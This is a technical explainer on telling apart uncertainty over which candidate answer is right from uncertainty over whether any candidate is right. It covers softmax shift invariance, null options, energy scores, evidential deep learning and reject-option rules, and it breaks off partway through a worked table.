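# Telling apart uncertainty about which answer is right from uncertainty about whether any answer exists

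## The two kinds of uncertainty and the three fields that study them

A machine-learning model that picks an answer from a set of candidates can go wrong in two ways. It can pick the wrong candidate when another is right, or it can pick a candidate when none is right. For example, a model might be asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and given the options Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Many people hesitate between Canberra and Sydney, and the model may give the two similar scores. If Canberra is removed, the question still has an answer, but it is no longer on the list, and anyone who assumes it is will probably choose Sydney.

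Selection uncertainty is doubt about which of several candidates is right, given that one of them is. Existence uncertainty is doubt about whether any right answer exists, or is among the candidates. The same distinction applies whether the candidates are answers, classes, software tools or passages of text. The probability that a candidate such as Canberra is right equals the probability that the list contains a right answer, times the probability that Canberra is right if it does. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.83, the product is about 0.42. A score that tracks only the second factor stays at 0.83 even when the list is unlikely to contain a right answer.

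Many common scores behave roughly like that. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos and found that deleting the right option hardly lowered the models' confidence in the option they then chose.

### Four situations that all get called "no answer"

The shortened Australian list is the simplest case because a right answer exists and someone left it out. This also happens outside examinations, such as when a search system gives a model only useless passages.

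In another case, the input belongs to no class that the model has learned, as when a classifier trained on dogs, frogs and birds receives a picture of a raccoon. Nobody deleted an option, and each class is the right answer for some other picture. A model that has learned about Canberra can notice when it is missing from a list of options, but this classifier has never learned the class "raccoon", so it can't notice in the same way that the right answer is missing.

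A question can also have no answer as posed. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) separates three reasons for this. The question may break a formal rule, such as by asking for a number divided by zero. The evidence supplied may leave the answer open, as when a passage never mentions the date that the question asks for. Or the question may rest on a false premise ("In what year did Sydney become the capital of Australia?"). Some evidence suggests that the reasons matter inside models as well. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one fact from a model's internal activations, to detect unanswerable questions. Probes trained on one dataset worked well on others whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. This supports treating the three reasons separately, but it does not by itself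 prove that probes fail when the reason changes.

Lastly, an answer may exist that the model does not know. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) is entirely about whether a language model has enough knowledge to answer a given query. This case is borderline because its classification depends on where the candidate answers come from. If the examiner supplies a complete list, the model's ignorance is selection uncertainty, because the right answer is on the list but the model cannot pick it out. But a model often drafts its own candidates. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), one method has the model choose among its own answers, adds "None of the above" to the list, and uses the probability of that extra option as a warning sign. If the model never learned the fact, the right answer may instead be missing from the candidates it drafted.

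The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is hard to draw in experiments. A model that picks Sydney from the shortened list may have missed the deletion, or may have thought the answer was Sydney all along. To separate these cases, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, first asked mathematics questions with the right option present, then deleted it and looked separately at the questions that the model had solved in every run. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose a wrong option on 52.2% of all the shortened questions, although the instructions told it to abstain when no listed option was valid. It still did so on 45.5% of the questions it had reliably solved, so not knowing the answer explains only a small part of the failure.

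### Scores, thresholds and measures

A classifier usually first gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

| Candidate | Logit | Share with Canberra listed | Share with Canberra deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.83 | – |
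| Sydney | 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The invented logits in the table stay the same after the deletion, though a real language model given the new list would produce somewhat different ones. Sydney's share still rises from 0.11 to 0.67 because the three remaining shares must add up to 1.

Confidence normally means the highest share, so 0.83 in one case and 0.67 in the other. With language models there is an extra step. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on the Spanish entrance examination for medical specialists. It took the probability that each model gave to each option number as the start of its reply, divided it by the total for all the options, and used the highest result as the confidence. This division discards any probability given to replies outside the list. If the options together received only 0.2,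 and one of them 0.15, the confidence would be 0.75.

In selective prediction, a system answers only if its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, give the two standard measures of the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate under right-or-wrong scoring. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 3 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 5%. Lowering the threshold so that it answers 90 and gets 12 wrong raises coverage to 90% and risk to about 13%.

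These figures depend on the test set. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that test data must include examples of the kind the system should reject. If every test question has a right option, a good trade-off between coverage and risk is not evidence of how well the system handles existence uncertainty.

Calibration has the same weakness. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 answers given at confidence 0.8 should be correct. If the right option is removed from half of those questions and the model's confidence stays the same, only about 40 of the answers will be correct.

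AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Papers differ in what they count as a positive case. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* it is a correct answer. For Kamiński and colleagues it is an unanswerable question, and their probes scored between 0.77 and 0.97 when trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and tested on another. A high AUROC for detecting wrong answers therefore does not show that a score can also detect unanswerable questions.

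### Where the three fields began

Selective prediction is the oldest of the three fields. It began with the problem of when a recognition system should decline to decide, given that refusing avoids some errors but also discards some correct answers. C. K. Chow addressed this problem in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. The rule uses probabilities over the known classes only, and rejects an object when the highest of them falls below a threshold.

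Open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting inputs from classes never seen in training, began with a complaint about exactly this. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, asked how a system can recognize a few things in a world full of others. A biologist may want to find one species of fish, and the camera will record everything else that swims past. They argued that returning the likeliest class is not enough, because the system must also be able to label an input as unknown. They proposed a measure of how far a problem departs from the closed case:

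openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

With 10 classes in training, the same 10 as targets and 10 in testing, openness is 0. If the number of testing classes rises to 30 and the others stay the same, openness is about 29%.

Their explanation of the failure is geometric. A classifier that draws a boundary with dogs on one side and frogs and birds on the other will label everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any training picture, and a raccoon may well fall on that side. Scheirer and colleagues therefore added a penalty for "open space risk", the fraction of the space assigned to a class that lies far from known examples. Training has to balance this penalty against ordinary errors. *Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey, summarizes the disagreement with the older field as "uncertain is not unknown", meaning that an unknown input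 need not appear uncertain to the system. The survey also finds the old method of adding a "background" or "garbage" class insufficient. Adding "none of the above" to a list of options is a similar approach.

The third field grew out of reading comprehension, where a system receives a passage and a question about it. In 2018 the dataset SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer, so a system had to decide whether the text contained an answer before looking for the best one. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* uses pairs from this dataset in which an answerable and an unanswerable question share one passage. Because the passage is the same and the unanswerable question can be an ordinary one, a detector of unfamiliar text has little basis for telling the two questions apart.

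### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

Pattern recognition drew a similar distinction twenty years before open-set recognition was named. In 1993 Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson distinguished ambiguity rejection, for objects that fit several classes, from distance rejection, for objects that fit none. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) illustrates the difference with three classes. An ordinary classifier always outputs one class. Chow's rule can also output the set of all three, meaning that the object could be any of them. Dubuisson and Masson's rule can also output the empty set, which it does when the density of training data around the object, counting all classes together, falls below a threshold.

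Le Capitaine and Frélicot also explain why scores that must add up to 1 are awkward for this purpose. One of the scores they describe is α / (α + d²), where α is a constant and d² is the squared distance from the centre of a class. With two classes and α = 1, an object at a squared distance of 1 from both centres scores 0.5 for each class, while an object at a squared distance of 99 from both scores 0.01 for each. Dividing each object's scores by their sum gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so the scores no longer distinguish the object between the two classes from the one far from both.

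In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues call the second kind novelty rejection and define both kinds more broadly. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the learned model fails to reproduce the true relation between input and answer, either because classes overlap or because the model is too simple. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar to anything in training. They explain that the kind of rejection a model supports depends on what it has learned. A model that estimates the probability of each class given the input supports only ambiguity rejection, while one that estimates how common such inputs are supports only novelty rejection. A model that estimates both together supports both kinds, but it is hard to build when inputs have many features.

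Ambiguity rejection corresponds fairly well to selection uncertainty. Novelty rejection is a poorer match for existence uncertainty, because an input can be unlike the training data and still have a right answer among the options. For example, a dog photographed in odd light is novel, but "dog" is still one of the available labels. A familiar input can also lack a right answer, as when the question about Australia's capital omits Canberra from the options.

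### Why the aleatoric and epistemic split does not match

Researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that no further learning removes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Ruggieri and Pugnana pair ambiguity rejection with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection with epistemic uncertainty. The same pairing may seem to extend to selection and existence uncertainty.

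Selection uncertainty, or doubt about which answer is right, can be epistemic or aleatoric. Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney about half the probability each because its training never established which of them is Australia's capital. This is purely selection uncertainty, because the right answer is among the candidates and only the choice is open. The data contain no randomness, and one more fact would settle the matter, so *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes this kind of doubt, about which answer is correct, as epistemic. If the question were about the result of a fair coin toss instead, the same even split would be aleatoric. Even that label is debatable, because *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance,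 which would make the doubt epistemic.

When a question leaves out information, the resulting uncertainty is also neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic, according to Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) in *Position*. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Nothing can reduce the uncertainty if the model must reply at once, but if it can ask a follow-up question, the user's answer may remove it.

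They also found that the definitions conflict on a toy problem in which a learner knows that an event is either certain to happen or certain not to, but not which. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining explanations disagree, and rates it as maximal here. Another counts how many explanations remain, and rates it as close to zero. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Someone who measured "epistemic uncertainty" to detect missing answers would therefore largely be measuring the other kind.

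They advise starting from the task, such as abstention, and picking estimators that suit it, regardless of their labels. One method they cite first checks whether the input is too far from the training data, then whether the softmax output is too uncertain, and either check can block the answer. Both checks could still miss the deletion of Canberra, because the question is familiar and a confidence of 0.67 in Sydney may be high enough to pass.

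## Theory: why softmax probabilities cannot show that no candidate fits

Suppose a search system scores three passages from a museum's website by how well each seems to answer a visitor's question, and at most one of them contains the answer. When a visitor asks about opening hours, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. When another asks whether dogs are allowed, all three passages look useless and the logits are −8, −9 and −10. Softmax gives the passages probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases.

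This happens because adding a constant a to a logit z multiplies its exponential by e^a:

e^(z + a) = e^a × e^z

Softmax has a property called shift invariance, which means that adding the same constant a to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The factor e^a appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Here a is −10, so the exponentials for the dog question are about 22,000 times smaller than those for opening hours, but each is the same fraction of its total.

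The two questions have the same shares, so any score computed from the shares alone is also the same for both. This includes entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, and the gap between the top two shares. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. The shares match even after this division, because the two sets of logits still differ by a constant.

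### The factor that softmax leaves out

For the museum's passages, the two-factor split from the previous section is:

P(passage is right) = P(some passage is right) × P(passage is right, given that some passage is)

Softmax shares always add up to 1. If they stood for the left-hand side, their sum would be the probability that some passage is right, so that probability would be 1 for every question. They make sense only as the last factor. The top passage can have a share of 0.665 whether the chance that the answer is somewhere in the three passages is 90% or 1 in 1,000, but its probability of being right is 0.60 in the first case and 0.0007 in the second.

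Softmax confidence can still fall when no candidate fits. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99. They attribute this to deep networks learning to extract the features that distinguish their classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so the activations in the last layer are weaker and the gaps between logits shrink. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, the highest probability drops from 0.665 to 0.51.

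Softmax confidence can drop when no class fits, but this is a side effect that depends on the input lacking the usual features. An image that shares features with a known class can still get high confidence. Pearce and colleagues found that such overlap in the last layer explained more of the failures than the better-known problem of confidence growing far from the training data. A multiple-choice question without its right option seems hard for the same reason, since its wording and remaining options are familiar.

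### Three ways to keep the level

The average logit is 1 for the opening-hours question and −9 for the dog question. Softmax cancels this average, the level of the logits, but several methods keep it.

A null option is an extra candidate that stands for "none of these". If its logit is fixed at 0, its exponential is 1, and its probability is

P(none) = 1 / (1 + sum of the candidates' exponentials)

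This comes to 0.083 for opening hours and 0.9995 for dogs. The top passage's probability for opening hours falls to 0.610, which now includes both factors of the decomposition (0.917 × 0.665).

A system can also score each candidate separately with a sigmoid, which turns one logit into one probability:

P(candidate is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low. Several can also be high at once, which suits a search system when two passages may both contain the answer.

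The last method takes the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, call its negative the energy of an input and use it to detect unfamiliar images. High energy means all the logits are low.

| Output | Opening hours (2, 1, 0) | Dogs (−8, −9, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax shares | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
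| Probability of a null option at 0 | 0.083 | 0.9995 |
| Separate sigmoids | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00005 |
| Log-sum-exp | 2.41 | −7.59 |

The null option and the log-sum-exp provide the same information. The sigmoid of 2.41 is 0.917, which is the total probability of the three passages when the null option is included.

Liu and colleagues also show that softmax confidence does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the highest logit minus the log-sum-exp. This is 2 − 2.41 for opening hours and −8 − (−7.59) for dogs, or −0.41 in both cases. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the log-sum-exp scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

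*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) interprets the log-sum-exp as the logarithm of the input's probability, up to an unknown constant. Multiplying the input's probability by the softmax probability of a class given that input yields the joint probability of input and class. The first factor measures how common the input is, so it suits novelty rejection better than existence uncertainty, even though this product resembles the decomposition above.

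### Why ordinary training leaves the level free

The numbers in the table are useful only if the logits are low when no candidate fits, and they were not low for the shortened Australian list in the previous section. With Canberra deleted, the remaining cities also had logits of 2, 1 and 0, so a null option with a logit of 0 would get a probability of only 0.083, although none of those cities is right.

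Most classifiers and language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the top passage is right, the cross-entropy is 0.41 with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and also 0.41 with every logit 10 lower. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) gives the gradient of this loss, which determines how training changes each logit. For the right answer, the gradient is the predicted probability minus 1, and for every other candidate it is the predicted probability. These values add up to 0, so nothing in the loss pushes the logits up or down together.

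The log-sum-exp is the average logit plus a part that depends only on the gaps between logits, which is 1.41 for both museum questions. Liu and colleagues say that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the right answer's logit. This is partly true, since training can increase the part that depends on the gaps. If the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 1 and −2, the average is still 1 but the log-sum-exp rises from 2.41 to 4.05. The highest softmax share also rises, from 0.665 to 0.95, so the softmax output already shows this change. The loss does not control the average, which is the only part that softmax hides.

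This suggests another reason why energy could beat confidence on images. Pearce and colleagues found that the last-layer weight vectors of trained classifiers are roughly equal in length and evenly spread in direction. If this held exactly, the vectors would sum to zero and, without bias terms, the average logit would be 0 for every image. Energy would then add no information to the full set of softmax shares. It could still rank images better than the highest share alone, because that share levels off near 1 while the gaps between logits keep growing.

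*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28, but argues that cross-entropy still constrains the scale of a language model's logits. It rewrites cross-entropy as a loss that depends on the size of the logits plus some further terms, which it interprets as a constraint. The rewriting is correct but does not support the conclusion, because the changes in the two parts cancel. If the first candidate is right, the size-dependent loss rises from 0.644 for logits of 20 and 18 to 0.660 for 30 and 28, while the further terms fall from −0.517 to −0.533, so the total is 0.127 in both cases.

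So if the level of a language model's logits carries information, that information came from something other than the loss. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes one influence on the level that has little to do with what the model knows. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a list of numbers called an output embedding, and multiplies it with the model's current internal state to get the token's logit. During training, the embeddings drift together in one direction, which adds the same amount to every logit. The paper cites earlier work that traced the drift to Adam, a widely used procedure for updating a model's weights.

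To fix this, they subtract the average embedding from every embedding after each training step. This changes no probability, loss or gradient, but it makes the average logit 0 for every input. If the three passages were the whole vocabulary, both sets of logits would become 1, 0 and −1, and the log-sum-exp would be 1.41 for both questions. Two models can therefore assign identical probabilities to every answer even though only one has an energy score that separates the questions.

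Developers also limit the overall level of the logits, mainly to avoid rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The largest should get a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds it to 128, the probability becomes 0.091. Many developers therefore add a penalty called z-loss. For the open language model OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives it as 0.0001 times the square of the log-sum-exp. Unlike cross-entropy, this penalty changes when all the logits shift by the same amount. But it pulls the log-sum-exp towards 0 whether or not the model has a good continuation, so if it worked perfectly, both museum questions would have a log-sum-exp of 0.

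Training has to treat inputs with and without a right candidate differently for the overall level of the logits to be informative. Liu and colleagues do this in a second version of their method, which penalizes high energy on the classifier's own images and low energy on a large collection of other images. A null option also needs training examples with no right candidate. When one of the real candidates is right, raising all the real candidates' logits together always lowers the loss, because it takes probability away from "none". Only examples labelled "none" have the opposite effect, so a model trained without them learns to ignore the null option.

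Separate sigmoids depend less on such examples. With the usual loss for yes/no predictions, the gradient with respect to the logits' shared level is the sum of the sigmoids minus the number of right candidates. For the opening-hours question this is 2.11 − 1, so training lowers the level. If the sum were below 1, training would raise it. Each sigmoid also learns from the many inputs for which its own candidate is wrong. But if every training question has exactly one right candidate, the model is never trained to reject all candidates at once, and it may fail to do so when none fits.

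### Evidence as a separate output

Evidential deep learning makes the amount of evidence an explicit output. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace softmax with a layer that gives each class a number e of zero or more, its evidence. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With K classes, the formulas are:

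S = sum of (e + 1) over all classes

expected probability of a class = (e + 1) / S

uncertainty = K / S

If three classes have evidence of 100 each, S is 303 and the uncertainty is about 0.01. If they have no evidence, S is 3 and the uncertainty is 1. The expected probabilities are one third each in both cases, so an ordinary softmax classifier that outputs only these probabilities would not distinguish a well-supported tie from a complete lack of support.

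This is close to the distinction between selection and existence uncertainty, but not the same. Sensoy and colleagues describe an uncertainty of 1 as the state in which any of the classes could be the true one. The class probabilities in the Dirichlet distribution still add up to 1, which leaves no probability for the case where every class is wrong. The model also cannot represent positive evidence for that case. Someone who knows that Sydney was never Australia's capital has reason to reject every proposed year for when it became the capital, which is different from having no idea about the year.

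Sensoy and colleagues penalize evidence for the wrong classes to teach the network to withhold evidence. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such a penalty matters. It treats an ordinary softmax classifier as an evidential one whose evidence for each class is the exponential of its logit. The formulas above would then give the museum passages an uncertainty of 0.21 for opening hours and 0.9998 for dogs.

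Their classifiers recognized 30 spoken commands and withheld an answer when uncertainty was too high. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of accepted answers were right, then measured the share of all recordings that the system accepted and classified correctly. When total evidence was the uncertainty measure, ordinary softmax training gave 62.00% on average, with wide variation between runs, and adding the penalty raised this to 80.36%. Entropy gave 88.41% without the penalty and 84.53% with it. Every recording contained one of the known commands, so the test covered only selection uncertainty. The results still fit the argument about cross-entropy, since total evidence became much more useful once the training loss depended on it.

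Critics doubt that the result should be called "evidence". *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that several of these methods train the network towards a fixed target. The target for each class is usually 1 plus the class's true probability multiplied by a constant ν, which the developer chooses. With three classes and ν = 100, S is 103 and the uncertainty is 0.03 for every familiar input, whether the network was trained on a thousand examples or a million. Real evidence should accumulate with more data, but when Shen and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of it, accuracy rose and the reported uncertainty hardly changed. They conclude that the methods work as energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs and should not be read as measures of how much the network has learned.

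*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes a network trained on 100,000 points from two well-separated groups, with ν, a number the developer picks, set to values from 1 to 500. Theory predicts an uncertainty of 2 / (2 + ν) on the training data, and the measurements followed it closely. The same data can therefore produce an uncertainty of 0.67 or 0.004, depending on ν. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also reject the absolute values and argue that such scores are meaningful only for comparing inputs. Comparing inputs may be enough to flag missing answers, but the threshold then has to be set using examples whose answers are known to be missing.

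A lack-of-evidence score may also rise with ordinary ambiguity. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) compares such a score with disagreement between human annotators who judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The rank correlation was 0.346, and the score was about twice as high for the most disputed quarter of pairs as for the least disputed quarter. Softmax entropy had a similar correlation, 0.390. The paper counts this as a success because the score rises where people do not know what to answer. But it is a drawback for detecting missing answers, since annotators who disagree are usually choosing between labels that both have some support.

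### Whether open-ended generation avoids the problem

One objection is that this argument does not apply to language models, because a chatbot usually chooses among all possible replies rather than three passages. At each step, its softmax gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole reply. "There is no answer" is one of those replies, so the list of candidates is complete.

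This is correct as a point about the formula. A reply that denies the question's premise acts as a null option, and the shift invariance of the softmax is not a problem because the softmax includes that option. But the model still has to give that reply the right probability, and it might not, for two reasons.

There are many ways to say that a question has no answer, and they split the probability between them. Suppose someone asks in what year Sydney became the capital of Australia, and a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to replies that reject the premise. If 20 wordings share this equally, each has 0.03. The reply "1901" could have 0.15 and be the most probable single reply, even though rejection is more probable overall. Long replies are at a further disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by another number below 1. A reply of ten tokens with a probability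 of 0.8 each has a total probability of only 0.11.

Ma and colleagues describe how training creates this competition. If one training example answers a request for a president's name with "Barack" and another with "George", each raises the probability of its own answer and lowers that of the other. In their example from the language model LLaMA-2, the most probable first name had a probability of only 0.377, although the model could name many presidents. Different wordings of "there is no answer" compete in the same way. Adding up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing would correct for this, but it requires sampling many replies or finding the wordings some other way.

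The other reason is that cross-entropy training on text teaches a model how often a reply follows a question like this one, not how likely it is that the question has no answer. People who write down a question and a reply usually have an answer. A question about the year a city became a capital resembles thousands of others that are answered with a year, so a wrong year fits the pattern well. As with any null option, the model learns to give "there is no answer" a high probability only from training examples in which that is the right reply. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can supply enough of these examples, whether the model applies what it learns to new kinds of question, and how well Ma and colleagues' logit-based scores work. A later section covers those scores.

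Multiple-choice tests often limit the probabilities to the listed options by dividing each option's probability by the sum for all the options. Before the division, a low sum could serve as a warning that no option fits, because it means that most of the probability went to other outputs. The warning is crude, though, because a model may start with "The answer is" instead of a bare letter, which lowers the sum without indicating any doubt about the options.

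### Attention when nothing matches

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) lists self-attention, which lets a language model draw on earlier tokens in a text, among the uses of softmax. Each attention head scores how well the earlier tokens match a query computed from the current token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. The weights add up to 1 even if nothing matches, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Many trained models develop a workaround called an attention sink, in which the head puts most of its weight on one token, often the first in the text, that contributes little to the average. Some designs build this in with a learned null score that takes part in the softmax but contributes no information. With a null score of 0, the three poor matches would together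 get a weight of 0.0005, so the head would pass on almost nothing. This handles the case where no earlier token matches, but it doesn't show whether any candidate answer is right, so the model's final output still needs a separate way to indicate that none is.

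## Theory: rules for declining to answer, and why one threshold does not serve both reasons

A system that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the top candidate is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so it is the cheaper choice when

1 − p < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c

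This is Chow's rule, the optimum rejection rule from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. When the penalty for declining is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. With the probabilities invented earlier for Australia's capital, a system would answer "Canberra", which has probability 0.83, but would decline when only Sydney is left, with probability 0.67. When the penalty is 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.6 and the system answers "Sydney" instead of declining.

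The arithmetic holds when p is the true probability of being right, so the rule can fail if p is wrong. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow's solution assumes that the joint distribution of inputs and classes is known. Developers rarely know it, so they commonly estimate the class probabilities from examples and use those estimates in the rule. With neural networks, the estimates are usually softmax shares, which add up to 1 over the listed classes, so the rule then assumes that the true class is always one of them.

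If q is the probability that the list contains a right answer, the condition for answering becomes

q × p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2 and p = 0.95, answering is worthwhile only if q is above 0.84. If q is 0.5, a stricter threshold on p does not help, because answering has an expected loss of 0.5 even when p = 1, compared with 0.2 for declining.

One score is enough when every input has a right class on the list. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) treats declining as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the model is right and that it is wrong. The best test ranks inputs by how much more likely they are under the first hypothesis than under the second, and the top softmax probability produces the same ranking if the classifier is calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate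 threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct a classifier that predicts "dog" too readily, but they don't account for the chance that every class is wrong.

### What the guarantees of selective prediction cover

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies systems that never make a mistake on the cases they answer. The paper assumes that the true classification rule belongs to a known set of possible rules. Its method keeps every rule that fits all the training examples, and answers only when all the remaining rules agree. The true rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be right.

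Suppose the task is to tell frogs from dogs by weight, and the possible rules are "dog if heavier than t", with t from 0.1 to 10 kg in steps of 0.1. If the heaviest frog in training weighs 0.5 kg and the lightest dog 2 kg, the rules that fit the training data have t between 0.5 and 1.9 kg. The system answers for animals up to 0.5 kg and above 1.9 kg, and declines in between. For a finite set of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove an upper limit on the share of cases declined, which is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. No such general limit exists for infinite sets. With linear classifiers, for example, the system must decline every case under some data distributions.

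All the rules answer "dog" for a raccoon weighing 7 kg. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof assumes that one of the rules gives the right answer for every animal, and no rule in the set can output "raccoon".

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) offers a guarantee on the error rate of ordinary trained networks. The algorithm takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a labelled sample and a target error rate. It tries a series of thresholds, counts the errors among the answers that pass each one, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate how high the true error rate could be. For a single threshold, a developer who sees no errors in 1,000 answers can be 99.9% sure that the true rate is below about 0.7%. With a target of 1% and the same level of certainty, the classifier answered 78.6% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and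 got 0.92% of those wrong.

The guarantee requires the labelled sample and the later cases to come from the same distribution. Suppose a system answers 78% of ordinary pictures with an error rate of 1%. After deployment, 100 of every 1,000 pictures show animals outside the known classes, and half of those pass the threshold. The system answers 702 of the 900 ordinary pictures, 7 of them wrongly, and 50 of the others, all wrongly. Its error rate is 57 out of 752, or 7.6%. Coverage has only dropped from 78% to 75%, so someone who monitors how often the system answers would hardly notice the rise in errors.

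The guarantee would still hold if the labelled sample contained pictures with no valid class in the same proportion as in use, and the developer counted every answer to them as an error. The proof does not depend on the quality of the score, but a poor score can make the guarantee useless because the algorithm can only move the threshold. If pictures with no valid class score as high as correctly classified ones, the algorithm may find no threshold that meets the target.

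### A rule with two scores

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the optimal rule for a system that meets both hard familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones. It says to decline an input x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p(x)) + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

The symbols mean the following:

- p(x) is the probability of the likeliest class, given that x is a familiar input.
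- P_in(x) is the density of familiar inputs at x, or how common inputs like x are among those that belong to a known class.
- P_out(x) is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x.
- c_in is the cost of declining a familiar input.
- c_out is the cost of answering an unfamiliar one.
- 1 − c_in − c_out is the cost of answering a familiar input wrongly.

These costs also absorb how common unfamiliar inputs are and how many inputs the system may decline.

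The rule comes from comparing the loss from answering with the loss from declining at each x. The loss from answering is (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p(x)) for familiar inputs, weighted by P_in(x), plus c_out for unfamiliar ones, weighted by P_out(x). The loss from declining is c_in, weighted by P_in(x). Dividing both losses by P_in(x) gives the formula. If P_in(x) is zero, the system should always decline.

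The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds. c_in is fixed at 0.2 and c_out at 0.3, so the penalty for a wrong answer to a familiar input is 0.5.

| Picture | p(x) | P_out(x) / P_in(x) | Weighted sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 | answer |
| Blur that could be a frog or a bird | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 | decline |
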